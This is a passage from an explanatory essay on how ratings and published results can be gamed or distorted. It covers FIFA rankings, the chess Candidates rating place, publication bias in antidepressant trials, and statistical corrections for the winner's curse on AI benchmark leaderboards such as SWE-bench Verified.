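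A highly rated team may still prefer not to play. Suppose it is 300 points above its opponent in a friendly on an official date. Its expected result is 0.76, so a win adds 2.4 points, a draw subtracts 2.6 and a loss subtracts 7.6. If the ratings are accurate, these gains and losses average out to zero. But a team that holds the last place in the top pot by two points could lose that place if it draws or loses before the pots are set, and it can avoid that risk by not playing. FIFA's *France on top as new Ranking formula introduced* (2018) confirms that inactive teams keep all their points, and the new system has no minimum number of matches.

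The incentive is stronger if the team's rating is too high, which is more likely after a lucky run. Suppose a team is rated 60 points above an opponent of equal strength. The formula gives it an expected result of 0.56, but the team will average 0.50, so it will lose about 0.6 points on average in a friendly and 1.4 in a qualifier. These losses are small compared with the 15 points a team could lose by winning a friendly under the old formula, though the two scales differ. They can still matter at the top, where only three points separated France and Belgium in the first ranking under the new system.

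The formula also makes no allowance for home advantage, which federations can exploit. Szczecinski and Roatis (2022) found in *FIFA ranking* that adding one clearly improved the formula's predictions. A federation that arranges its friendlies at home can therefore expect to gain a few points unrelated to its team's strength.

FIFA also kept an element of the best-results approach. In the knock-out rounds of major tournaments, teams can gain points but not lose them. Szczecinski and Roatis counted 124 matches up to October 2021 in which this rule or the shoot-out rule applied. Together, the two rules added 1,739 points to a total of about 255,000, or 0.7%. This inflation was small overall, but the points went to the teams that had reached those matches.

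The low weight for friendlies appears to have little to do with accuracy. When Szczecinski and Roatis gave every match the same importance and allowed larger rating changes after each one, their formula predicted results slightly better than FIFA's. Giving friendlies full weight would use more of the information in them, but teams would also risk more by trying out new players.

Teams kept playing friendlies, which made up 1,019 of the 2,964 matches in the same period. That doesn't show how much the new formula changed their behaviour, because many federations had fewer friendlies to avoid once the Nations Leagues began. From September 2018, these new competitions took over most of the dates for friendlies in Europe and in North and Central America, as SBS's *FIFA rankings 'loophole' likely to disappear after World Cup draw* had explained the year before.

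### Nakamura and the rating place in chess

Chess players can also protect a high rating by not playing. This became a problem for FIDE because one of the eight places in the 2026 Candidates Tournament went to the player with the highest average rating over six monthly lists, from August 2025 to January 2026. To qualify, a player needed at least 40 games over the twelve lists to January 2026, including at least 15 within six consecutive lists. FIDE's regulations set no minimum strength for opponents in those games.

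Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, had a high enough rating but had not played enough games. In the autumn of 2025 he entered a series of small North American events that he described as "Mickey Mouse" tournaments. They included the state championships of Louisiana and Iowa, where he played opponents rated as low as 1800, and the Maritime Open in Canada. He reached 40 games in November at the Washington Dulles Open, where he shared first place. Colodro (2025) wrote in *Nakamura shares first place at Dulles Open* that this left him the clear favourite for the place.

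Nakamura met the requirement as FIDE had written it. Magnus Carlsen, the only player rated above him, called the strategy shameless but "probably the right thing to do", and said the system needed fixing. The minimum made a top player compete, but the games gave FIDE very little evidence of whether he was still one of the best in the world.

The games also raised Nakamura's rating because of the 400-point rule. In the Elo system, a player should gain nothing on average by choosing weak opponents, since the expected result is already high. But FIDE treated any rating gap above 400 points as 400, which put the stronger player's expected result at 92%. A top player therefore gained at least 0.8 points from every win, however weak the opponent. Nakamura gained nine points from 11 wins in Louisiana and Iowa, according to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025).

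Since 1 October 2025, FIDE has used the full rating gap for the roughly 70 players rated above 2650. The table shows how this changes the stronger player's gains and losses. FIDE calculates these players' rating changes by multiplying the difference between their actual and expected results by 10.

| Rating gap used | Expected result | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at 400 points | 92% | +0.8 | −4.2 | −9.2 |
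| Full gap, example | 99% | +0.1 | −4.9 | −9.9 |
| Full gap above 735 points | 100% | 0 | −5 | −10 |

Under the cap, a player could make up for a draw with about five wins. At an expected result of 99%, it takes 49.

Emil Sutovsky, FIDE's chief executive, confirmed that Nakamura had triggered the change but said that at least five other players above 2650 had regularly entered events with very weak opponents. The grandmaster David Howell thought the effect had never been large, and objected that the change would hurt professionals who depend on open tournaments for a living, because they would have to accept a likely loss of rating points or stay away. The change removes a reward for playing weak opponents, but it may also discourage these professionals from entering.

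### Combining a rating with a minimum

Howell suggested a narrower rule for the Candidates place, a minimum average rating for a player's opponents. This would have dealt with the main gap in the 40-game requirement without changing anyone else's rating. It would also have made the place harder to reach for players who aren't invited to elite events.

FIDE instead dropped the rating place from the qualification rules for the 2028 Candidates. Players can now qualify only through two large tournaments, a new tour and the FIDE Circuit. In its announcement, FIDE said it wanted to put more emphasis on results achieved during the cycle, and it didn't mention Nakamura. Players can no longer reach the Candidates by protecting a rating or collecting easy games, but a player who has been among the world's best for years can miss out after a few poor events.

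Ratings still affect which players get invitations, so a top player may have reason to avoid risk. Sutovsky said FIDE was considering rating decay, under which an inactive player's rating would gradually fall. Football's rating has no such rule.

A minimum divisor discouraged teams from skipping matches only until they had played the minimum number, and football's minimum was too low to matter in the seasons when teams had most to gain from skipping. The Elo formula handled friendlies better because it removed the penalty for winning them, but it needs a separate rule to make highly rated competitors play. Chess had such a rule, a 40-game minimum, but until October 2025 its formula gave top players too many points for beating weak opponents. The minimum and the corrected formula were both in force for only the last few months of the qualifying period, which was too short to show how players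 would have adapted.

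## Correcting for results that were never published

Anyone can look up the friendlies that Poland played or the tournaments that Nakamura entered, but readers of an AI leaderboard often have only the scores that developers chose to publish. Medical researchers have long had the same problem. They judge treatments using *meta-analysis*, which pools the results of many studies into one estimate. The usual method weights each study's estimated effect by one over its squared standard error. If one study estimates an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and another estimates 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, the first counts four times as much and the pooled effect is 0.26.

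Pooling studies reduces sampling error but does not correct *publication bias*, which arises when favourable results are more likely to be published. Adding more studies selected in the same way makes the biased estimate look more precise.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

Measuring publication bias directly requires a list of all the studies, including unpublished ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for new drugs, because companies must register in advance every trial they intend to use to win approval. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals published.

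| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published in line with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs did better than placebo in both sets of data, but the overall effect was 32% larger in the journals. For individual drugs, the excess ranged from 11% to 69%.

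Missing trials explain only part of this. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the results of every trial of fluoxetine and of one form of paroxetine were published, yet the effects were still about a tenth smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals. Some articles had reported a more favourable analysis than the one the FDA reviewed. An AI developer does much the same if it enters every benchmark but picks the best prompt or run for each.

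*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants, for a total of 105. Journals published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the negative ones. By subtraction, they published 11 of the 16 negative trials of the newer drugs, compared with 14 of 36 for the older ones, so publication bias may have decreased.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. A developer that tests its own model decides alone whether to publish the results.

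### Looking for bias in small studies

Most researchers can't consult a regulator's file, so they look for traces of the missing results in the published ones. One trace is that small studies tend to report larger effects. Journals often favour statistically significant results, which by convention lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A small study has a large standard error, so it needs a large estimate to get published.

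In the invented example below, the true effect is always 0.2 and journals publish only significant positive results.

| Standard error of the study | Share of studies published | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.50 |

If the journals contain equally many studies of each size, pooling them gives 0.23.

*Trim-and-fill* starts from a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its standard error. Without selection, the points should spread evenly on both sides of the true effect, more widely for small studies. The method estimates how many of the most favourable results have no counterpart on the other side, removes them, and recalculates the centre. It repeats this until the estimate stops changing. Then it puts the removed studies back, adds a mirror image of each, and pools the whole set.

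This correction works if the missing studies are the ones with the least favourable estimates. Journals that select on statistical significance produce a different pattern of missing studies, because they also reject small studies with moderately good results.

PET-PEESE uses regression instead. PET, the precision-effect test, fits a straight line to the published effects:

effect = a + b × standard error

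The intercept a is the predicted result of a study so large that its standard error is zero. In the invented example, PET gives 0.11, which is too low. The average published effect hardly changes among the larger studies but rises steeply as studies get smaller, so a straight line falls too low when extended to a standard error of zero. PEESE replaces the standard error with its square, which bends the line in roughly the right way, and gives 0.18. PET is usually better when the true effect is zero, so researchers run it first and switch to PEESE only if PET's estimate is significantly different from zero.

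Both methods also assume that small and large studies measure the same effects on average. If researchers plan bigger studies when they expect a smaller effect, the large studies will report smaller effects even if every result is published. A small trial may also give patients more intensive care than a large one can, which could increase the effect it measures.

The antidepressant trials show that selective publication can also leave no visible trace. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* includes funnel plots of the published trials for each of the 12 drugs, and none of them looks lopsided. Someone who saw only the published trials could have concluded that little was missing. Selection among trials of similar size would leave the plots symmetrical, since it raises all the published effects by similar amounts.

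### p-curve and selection models

A *p-value* is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true effect is zero. The *p-curve* method uses only significant results and examines how their p-values are distributed between 0 and 0.05. If there is no effect, all values in that range are equally likely, so a fifth of them should be below 0.01. If each study had a 50% chance of reaching significance, about 54% should be below 0.01. The method finds the effect size that best matches the published p-values.

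p-curve doesn't need to know how many insignificant results are missing, but it does assume that all significant results had the same chance of publication. It also describes only the studies that reached significance. If true effects vary, those studies will have larger effects on average than all the studies that researchers ran.

A *selection model* describes the publication process explicitly. Let f(x) be the density of results before selection, meaning how likely each result x is, and let w(x) be the chance that a result of x gets published. The density of published results is then

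g(x) = w(x) f(x) / ∫ w(t) f(t) dt

The integral in the denominator is the overall chance of publication. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of the published results add up to one. Suppose the true effect is zero, so 5% of studies reach significance by chance. If journals publish all of those but only a tenth of the others, then 1,000 studies lead to 50 significant published results and 95 insignificant ones. About a third of the published results are significant, even though the true effect is zero.

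Researchers usually assume that w(x) is constant except for steps at the conventional significance levels, then find the step heights and true effects that make the published results most probable. Doubling w(x) everywhere doesn't change the formula's result, so researchers can use published results to estimate how much more likely one kind of result is to appear than another, but not how many studies are missing in total.

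### Estimating the chance of publication

Andrews and Kasy (2019) prove in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* that researchers can estimate these relative chances from data without assuming a shape for w(x). They give one method that uses repeat experiments and another that uses only the published studies.

Suppose other teams repeat a set of published experiments with new participants and the same sample sizes. If journals did not select for significance, the original and the repeat would be two draws from the same distribution, so a significant original followed by an insignificant repeat should be as common as the reverse. If journals are ten times more likely to publish significant results, the first pattern will be ten times as common as the second among published studies. This assumes that publication depended only on the original result, which is plausible if the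 teams choose which experiments to repeat beforehand and report every repeat, but not if repeats are published mainly when they fail to confirm the original.

When nobody has repeated the studies, Andrews and Kasy compare published studies with different standard errors. Without selection, the results of small studies should look like those of large ones with extra noise added. If insignificant results are scarce among the small studies, the size of the shortfall shows how strong the selection was. Like trim-and-fill and PET-PEESE, this method assumes that true effects are unrelated to standard errors.

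For 18 laboratory experiments in economics, replications implied that an insignificant result was only 2.9% as likely to be published as a significant one. Comparing standard errors gave a similar estimate of 3.8%. But the replication team had picked the most important significant finding from each paper, so both estimates also reflect its choices. Journals alone were probably less selective than the estimates suggest.

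Andrews and Kasy use these chances to correct each study separately. Their corrected estimate is the true effect for which, after selection, a published result would be equally likely to fall above or below the one that appeared. The correction matters most for results just past the significance threshold and has little effect on very strong ones. Of the 18 original 95% intervals, 16 excluded zero, and 6 did after correction. In a set of 73 psychology experiments, the number fell from 62 to 28.

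They also examined 1,000 estimates of how minimum wages affect employment, from 37 studies. Insignificant results were about 30% as likely to appear as results showing significant job losses, and the correction cut the average estimated effect by more than half, from 0.041 to 0.018. A regression on the standard error, the basis of PET, did not detect significant bias in the same data.

One estimate depended heavily on the choice of model. The relative chance of publication for studies that found significant job gains was 0.70 in the main model, 0.23 in a model that assumed true effects were normally distributed, and 1.17 with a more flexible method. Selection need not favour significant results. For studies of mass deworming and children's weight, Andrews and Kasy's working paper *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) estimates that insignificant results were more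 likely to be in the collection, though the estimate was noisy enough to be consistent with no selection.

### No method works best everywhere

In *Correcting for Bias in Psychology*, Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019) tested the main corrections on simulated studies, where they knew the true effect. They varied the strength of publication bias, how much the true effect differed between studies, and how much the simulated researchers had adjusted their analyses to get significant results. No method consistently beat the others. Carter and colleagues recommended applying several methods, checking which conditions make each one fail, and reporting how the conclusion changes between them.

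Comparisons like this are also open to selective reporting. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (*Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, 2025) point out that statisticians usually test a new method on simulations they designed themselves, which may favor that method. They propose shared benchmarks that other researchers keep extending, and built a prototype for methods that correct for publication bias. They expect such a benchmark to rule out poor methods rather than identify a single best one.

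They also discuss how to combine results into a leaderboard, where some of the same problems arise as on AI leaderboards. If a method fails to produce an answer on difficult data and the organisers leave those cases out, the method's average improves. Someone could also shift the overall ranking by adding many similar simulations, as an AI developer can by reporting several similar mathematics tests.

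### What carries over to leaderboards

Methods that compare small and large studies are of little use on a leaderboard like SWE-bench Verified, where every system attempts the same 500 tasks. The standard errors differ slightly, but only because the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) depends on the score, p. It gives 2.2 points for a system at 60% and 1.8 for one at 79%. In a regression, higher scores would therefore go with smaller standard errors, whatever results the developers had withheld. Publication bias produces the opposite pattern, so this effect could hide some of it.

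Arena's standard errors vary much more, because models collect different numbers of votes. Arena also shows the best models more often, so strong models tend to have smaller standard errors, which violates the assumption that true scores and standard errors are unrelated. Comparing scores across benchmarks of different sizes violates it too, since a 50-question test and a 14,000-question test usually differ in difficulty and subject as well as length.

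p-curve has no obvious use either, because leaderboards have no fixed significance level. The nearest equivalent is the current top score. Suppose a developer tests one model on 500 questions, would publish any score above the old record of 77%, and publishes 78%. Andrews and Kasy's method of correction then gives a true score of about 76.2%. It gives the same answer if the developer kept making independent attempts until one passed 77%, because the first score to pass has the same distribution however many attempts it took. But few outsiders know what score would have persuaded a developer to keep quiet.

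Selection by highest score needs a different formula. Let f(x) be the density of a single score and F(x) the chance that a single score is below x. For x to be the best of k independent attempts, one attempt must score x and the other k − 1 must all be lower. Any of the k attempts could be the best, so the density of the published score is

g(x) = k F(x)^(k − 1) f(x)

This is a selection model in which w(x) = F(x)^(k − 1), the chance that x beats the other attempts. The integral in the denominator equals 1/k because exactly one of the k attempts gets published.

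Unlike in journals, w(x) on a leaderboard depends on the true score. A journal that favors significant results applies the same threshold to everyone, but a score of 78% is likely to be the best of ten scores for a weak model and unlikely for a strong one. Andrews and Kasy note the same difficulty for a researcher who runs two experiments and always reports the more significant one. Their basic model doesn't apply in that case, but they can still correct the results if they have repeat experiments.

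The number of attempts, k, and the true score can't both be estimated from one published score. A 78% could come from a single attempt by a model with a true score of 78%, or from the best of twenty attempts by a model whose true score is several points lower. Choosing the explanation that makes the data most probable doesn't help, because the best of many attempts varies less than a single score. If the true score can take whatever value fits best, the peak of the published score's probability density is about 1.5 times as high for the best of five as for one attempt, and about twice as high for the best of twenty. This method would therefore choose the largest k allowed, whatever the published score was.

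A large collection of published scores would contain a little more information. The best of twenty scores has a standard deviation about half that of a single score, so unusually small variation might suggest heavy selection. But systems on a leaderboard also differ in their true scores, usually by far more than their scores vary by chance, and an outsider can't separate the two sources of variation without further assumptions.

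### Correcting one score for an unknown number of attempts

An outsider can still calculate what the true score would be for each plausible number of attempts. This *sensitivity analysis* shows how far a conclusion depends on something unknown. For a published 78% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500), or 1.85 points. If all the attempts had the same true score and independent errors, the correction for the best of k attempts is 1.85 times m(k), the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. That is 2.2 points for the best of five (1.85 × 1.16) and 3.5 points for the best of twenty (1.85 × 1.87).

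The table gives the corrected score, in per cent, for independent errors and for two levels of correlation between them.

| Attempts, k | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| 5 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 77.3 |
| 10 | 75.1 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| 20 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| 50 | 73.8 | 75.1 | 76.7 |

Recalculating the standard error at the corrected score would lower these figures by at most 0.3 points.

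The figures for independent errors overcorrect when variants answer the same questions, because luck that all the variants share doesn't add to the gain from picking the highest score. If their errors have a correlation of r, the correction should be multiplied by √(1 − r). For the best of twenty variants, it falls from 3.5 points to 2.4 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.1 at 0.9. These two correlations, which the table uses, are close to the 0.46 and 0.92 that Yang and Chen found for sibling models.

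Real differences between the variants also make the correction smaller. If the true scores of ten variants had a standard deviation of 2 points and their errors were independent, luck would account for 1.9 points of the winner's score instead of 2.9. The column for independent errors is therefore close to a worst case for a developer that made k separate attempts and published the best. The correction could be larger for a developer that used each score to decide what to change next, because luck can build up over successive attempts.

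A reader can also estimate how many attempts it would take for luck to explain a lead. Suppose the developer leads by 2 points over a rival that made a single attempt and scored 76%. If errors are independent across the developer's attempts, the expected gain from luck in picking the best of five exceeds that lead. At a correlation of 0.5 it takes ten attempts, and at 0.9 more than a thousand. Luck in choosing among variants is therefore a poor explanation for the lead if they were near-copies of one another, but the lead means little if they were quite different and the developer probably made a dozen attempts.

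Each corrected score has its own margin of error. Andrews and Kasy's approach, applied to the density for the best of k attempts, gives a 95% interval of 74.4% to 81.6% for one attempt and 72.4% to 76.2% for the best of twenty independent ones. The second interval excludes the published 78%. A reader who knows only that k was between 1 and 50 has to allow for anything from 71.9% to 81.6%.

A leaderboard couldn't fairly apply one of these corrections to everyone. If it subtracted 3.5 points from every score, a developer that had made a single attempt would lose points for luck it never had, and would have a reason to make twenty attempts next time.

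### An attempt with published machine learning results

*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) applied a selection model to published results from machine learning programs that use brain scans or speech recordings to tell patients with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. In this field, larger studies tend to report lower accuracy. More data should make a program better, or at least no worse, so the pattern suggests that the small studies overstate accuracy.

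Their model describes the accuracy y that a team finds with data from n people as

y = A + αn^β + error

A is the accuracy that the field would approach with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so the second term is a penalty that shrinks as n grows. The error's mean and standard deviation are both proportional to 1/√n, and the mean is positive to allow for teams that tune their programs on the test data. In the model, a team publishes only if its accuracy passes a threshold, which Saidi and colleagues estimate from the lowest accuracy reported by studies of similar size. They choose the parameter values that best reproduce both the average and the spread of the published accuracies.

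In one simulated field, a program built with data from 100 people has a true accuracy of about 74%. Before selective publication, tuning on the test data adds 4.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The method recovered the true curve well from the published results alone. It also did well in a more realistic simulation, where 20 teams trained actual classifiers after making a common mistake that leaks information from the test data. In both simulations, teams selected their results in the way the model assumes.

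For real studies, Saidi and colleagues compared the estimated limit A with the accuracy of a later, larger study of the same condition.

| Condition, from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later study | People or scans in later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

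Two of the three later results are inside the intervals, but the intervals are 11 to 13 points wide, so this is a lenient test. The third is 12 points below the estimate. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the autism program could still improve. That is possible, but the correction may also have removed too little of the bias, and one large study isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Saidi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth to check the estimates against.

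The method relies on studies of very different sizes, so it is of little use for a leaderboard with one fixed set of questions. It might suit a collection of papers that test similar AI systems on samples of different sizes. Even then, it assumes that all the programs in a field lie on one learning curve, which would be hard to defend for language models that differ in design, training data and cost.

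### Why a fresh retest is stronger evidence

A retest replaces most of these assumptions with new data. If an independent tester gives the chosen model 500 new questions of the same kind, the score is right on average whether the developer made one attempt or fifty. The tester doesn't need to know how correlated the attempts were, how much their true scores differed, or whether the developer tuned each variant on the scores of earlier ones. The 95% interval from the retest is under eight points wide with 500 questions and under four with 2,000. Both are narrower than the range of almost ten points for an unknown k between 1 and 50.

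Researchers can learn much more about a model's true score from a single retest than about the developer's conduct. If the developer published its only attempt, the retest has an even chance of scoring lower. If it published the best of twenty equally good, independent attempts, the retest is effectively a twenty-first attempt and will score lower 20 times out of 21. A single drop could therefore occur in either case. Retests of many models would show whether published scores fall on average, and with enough retests, researchers could use Andrews and Kasy's repeat-experiment method to study how results were selected for publication.

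The retest score should be used alone, because averaging it with the published score would only reduce the effect of luck, as new votes do on the Arena.

Whoever runs the retests must publish all of them. If a tester reports only the models whose scores drop sharply, the retests will exaggerate the problem. If a developer can commission several retests and release only the best one, the published score is again a best-of-k result. The FDA comparison was convincing because the agency's files covered failed trials as well as successful ones, so Turner and colleagues could count the missing results instead of estimating them.

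## Correcting scores when every entry is on record

An outsider who sees one published score has to guess how many attempts the developer made and how similar they were. SWE-bench publishes task-by-task results for the entries on its Verified board, so anyone can count those entries, measure how often they fail on the same tasks, and see how close the others came to the top score. The remaining unknown is how much of each gap between scores is real. Statisticians have several methods for estimating this, but they don't all measure the same quantity.

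Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish three quantities. Suppose entry A has a true score of 76 and entry B has a true score of 75, but B wins with an observed score of 78 against A's 76. B's observed score is 3 points above its own true score and 2 points above the best true score on the board. Picking B instead of A loses 1 point of true score, which decision theorists call regret. Regret always equals the first quantity minus the second.

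A company about to use B needs to know about the 3 points, while someone tracking how good the best available system has become needs to know about the 2. A buyer who only has to choose between A and B may need no correction. In simulated experiments with two options, Berman and colleagues found that picking the highest uncorrected score kept regret lowest. Most of the corrections below try to estimate the winner's own true score.

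### Choosing on one half of the tasks and scoring on the other

The simplest method is *sample splitting*. The organisers divide the 500 tasks at random into two halves, find the entry with the highest score on one half, and publish its score on the other. Luck on the first half can still decide which entry wins, but it can't raise the published score. The method works like a retest, except that the organisers take the tasks from the original test instead of writing new ones.

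Splitting the tasks in half makes the published score less precise. At a score of 79.2%, the margin of error is about 3.6 points either way on 500 tasks and 5.0 on 250. The split also makes the choice of winner less reliable. If one entry is truly 2 points better than another and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it has an 86% chance of scoring higher on 500 tasks but only 78% on 250. The published score is right on average for the entry chosen on the first half, which may not be the entry that leads on all 500 tasks.

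*Cross-fitting* recovers some of the lost precision. After the first calculation, the organisers swap the halves, choose again, and average the two scores. But a different entry may win on each half, and then the average doesn't describe any one entry.

No formula avoids this trade-off completely. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) cites a proof by Stallard, Todd and Whitehead for a trial of two treatments. If researchers use the whole sample to choose the better treatment, no estimate of that treatment's effect from the same sample can be unbiased. Methods that use all the tasks to choose an entry can therefore reduce the bias but can't guarantee to remove it.

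They may still be preferable if their estimates vary less. Berman and colleagues found no method that was best in every case. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the two options were equal or fairly close. When one was clearly better, the uncorrected score did best, because luck rarely decided the winner.

### Shrinking scores towards the average

*Shrinkage* keeps all the tasks and pulls every score towards the group average. It multiplies each score's distance from that average by t²/(t² + s²), the share of a lead that is real, where t is the standard deviation of the true scores and s is the standard error. The organisers can estimate t from the scores when every entry is visible.

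Suppose five entries score 79%, 76%, 75%, 74% and 71% on 500 tasks. Their average is 75%, and the variance of their scores is 8.5 squared percentage points. Sampling error at 75% has a variance of about 3.75. If the errors are independent, real differences between the entries account for the remaining 4.75, or 56% of the variance. Multiplying the leader's 4-point advantage over the average by 56% reduces it to 2.2 points, for a corrected score of 77.2%.

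If the entries' errors have a correlation of 0.5, only half of the sampling variance contributes to differences between their scores. The share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences then rises to 78%, and the leader's corrected score rises to 78.1%. The organisers can estimate the correlation from the task-by-task results, but an outsider with only the final scores would have to assume a value.

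With few entries, the estimate of t is very uncertain. Shrinkage can also pull a truly exceptional entry down too far. On a long leaderboard with many weak entries, it pulls the leader down too little. The low scores make t large, so the formula treats nearly all of the leader's advantage as real, even if a dozen entries at the top are almost equal.

### Inference on winners

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) correct a winning score for the fact that we look at it because it won. Berman and colleagues outline the method. If the winner had scored below the runner-up, a different entry would have won, so the winner's possible scores follow a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The corrected estimate is the true score that would make the observed score the median of that cut-off curve.

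The table applies this to an invented winner that scores 79% on 500 tasks, with independent errors and a standard error of 1.9 points.

| Lead over the runner-up | Estimated true score |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks (4 points) | 79.0% |
| 10 tasks (2 points) | 78.5% |
| 5 tasks (1 point) | 77.1% |
| 3 tasks (0.6 points) | 75.3% |

The correction leaves a clear winner's score unchanged, as it should, but grows very quickly near a tie. For a lead of three tasks it is 3.7 points, although the higher-scoring of two equally good entries overstates its true score by only about 1.1 points on average. The corrected score is equally likely to be too high or too low, but it can be far too low.

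The same curve gives a confidence interval. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) describes a 95% interval that uses the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the winner's distribution, given that it won. This interval can become infinitely long near a tie, so Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also propose a hybrid that confines the answer to a wide interval built to cover the true scores of all the entries at once.

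Berman and colleagues found in their simulations that the hybrid's intervals were wider than necessary. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid divides its allowance for error between two steps, so it doesn't return to the ordinary interval even when the winner is far ahead of the rest.

### Rerunning the leaderboard on fewer tasks

Xu and colleagues designed RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), a correction for whole AI leaderboards. It uses a *bootstrap*, a method that estimates the effect of luck by drawing repeatedly from the data already collected. For the 173 entries and 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, RULER works as follows.

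1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and take every entry's result on each one.
2. Rank the 173 entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the entry that comes first and subtract its score on the original 500 tasks from its score on the draw. If an entry with 78.8% on the full test wins a draw with 82.1%, the excess is 3.3 points.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
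5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on fewer tasks contain more luck.

The average excess on Verified was about 1.5 points before the last step and 1.12 after it. The same calculation gives a correction for each lower place. Two entries were tied for the lead, so Xu and colleagues averaged the corrections for first and second place and subtracted the result, 0.90 points, from each score. That lowered both from 79.2% to 78.3%.

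Keeping each task's results together means that the draws preserve the correlation between entries, so nobody has to estimate a value for it.

Suppose two entries are equally good, but one leads by 2 points through luck. A bootstrap that draws 500 tasks treats those 2 points as a real advantage, so the same entry wins too many of the draws and the estimated luck is too small. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks makes random variation larger relative to the observed gap, so the wins are split more evenly between the two entries. However, a small draw can also hide a real gap.

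RULER also records how often each entry finishes at each rank. The tied leaders on Verified came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the entry in third place came first in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues report a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of its results. This range is 1st to 6th for both leaders.

They then group entries into tiers. Starting from the top, they add an entry to the current tier if at least one rank falls within its range and the ranges of all the entries already in the tier. The leading tier on Verified has 13 of the 173 entries, all with ranges that include 6th place. With ranges that cover 95% of the results instead of 80%, the tier has 24 entries.

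### The size of the corrections

Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 benchmarks, using results published between August 2024 and April 2026. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven were larger than 1 point. The leading tier had more than one entry in 12 of the benchmarks. The table shows seven of the 14 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in leading tier |
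|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2, replies to instructions | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench, prompts based on real users' requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
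| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 1 |

The size of the correction depends mostly on the number of tasks, but also on the leader's margin. The pooled LiveBench test has fewer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, yet its correction is smaller because its leader was well ahead and won 99% of the draws.

The top score on Verified rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.90 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer claiming the state of the art should lead by more than the estimated correction. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't show that those seven records were luck. The 0.90 points comes from a February 2026 snapshot, not from the board as it stood when each record was set. Each previous record was also the highest of many scores, so it was probably too high as well, and some of the luck would cancel in the difference between the two scores.

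Reducing the luck in the top score would take many more tasks. Using the 1.12-point estimate, Xu and colleagues calculate that Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected overstatement to half a point, and about 10,000 to reduce it to a quarter of a point.

### Checks against held-out tasks and known true scores

Xu and colleagues tested the correction with sample splitting. They ranked the entries and calculated the correction on half of each benchmark's tasks, then scored the winner on the other half, using 200 random splits per benchmark. Across the 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score had a mean size of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Both figures overstate the error on the full leaderboards, because chance affects scores about 1.4 times as much on half a benchmark as on a whole one.

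The average hides some failures. On Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18, but on LiveBench's instruction-following test the corrected score was still 3.2 points too high. The correction increased the error on two benchmarks with clear leaders. On one of them, the pooled LiveBench test, the winner's score went from 0.2 points too high to 0.6 points too low.

The methods were compared on 100 simulated leaderboards, where the true scores are known. Each leaderboard resembled Verified, with 173 entries and 472 tasks. In the table, the average overstatement is the bias that remains in the winner's score. The typical error, a root mean square, also includes ordinary sampling error in either direction.

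| Correction | Average overstatement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Bootstrap with all 472 tasks | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| RULER | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

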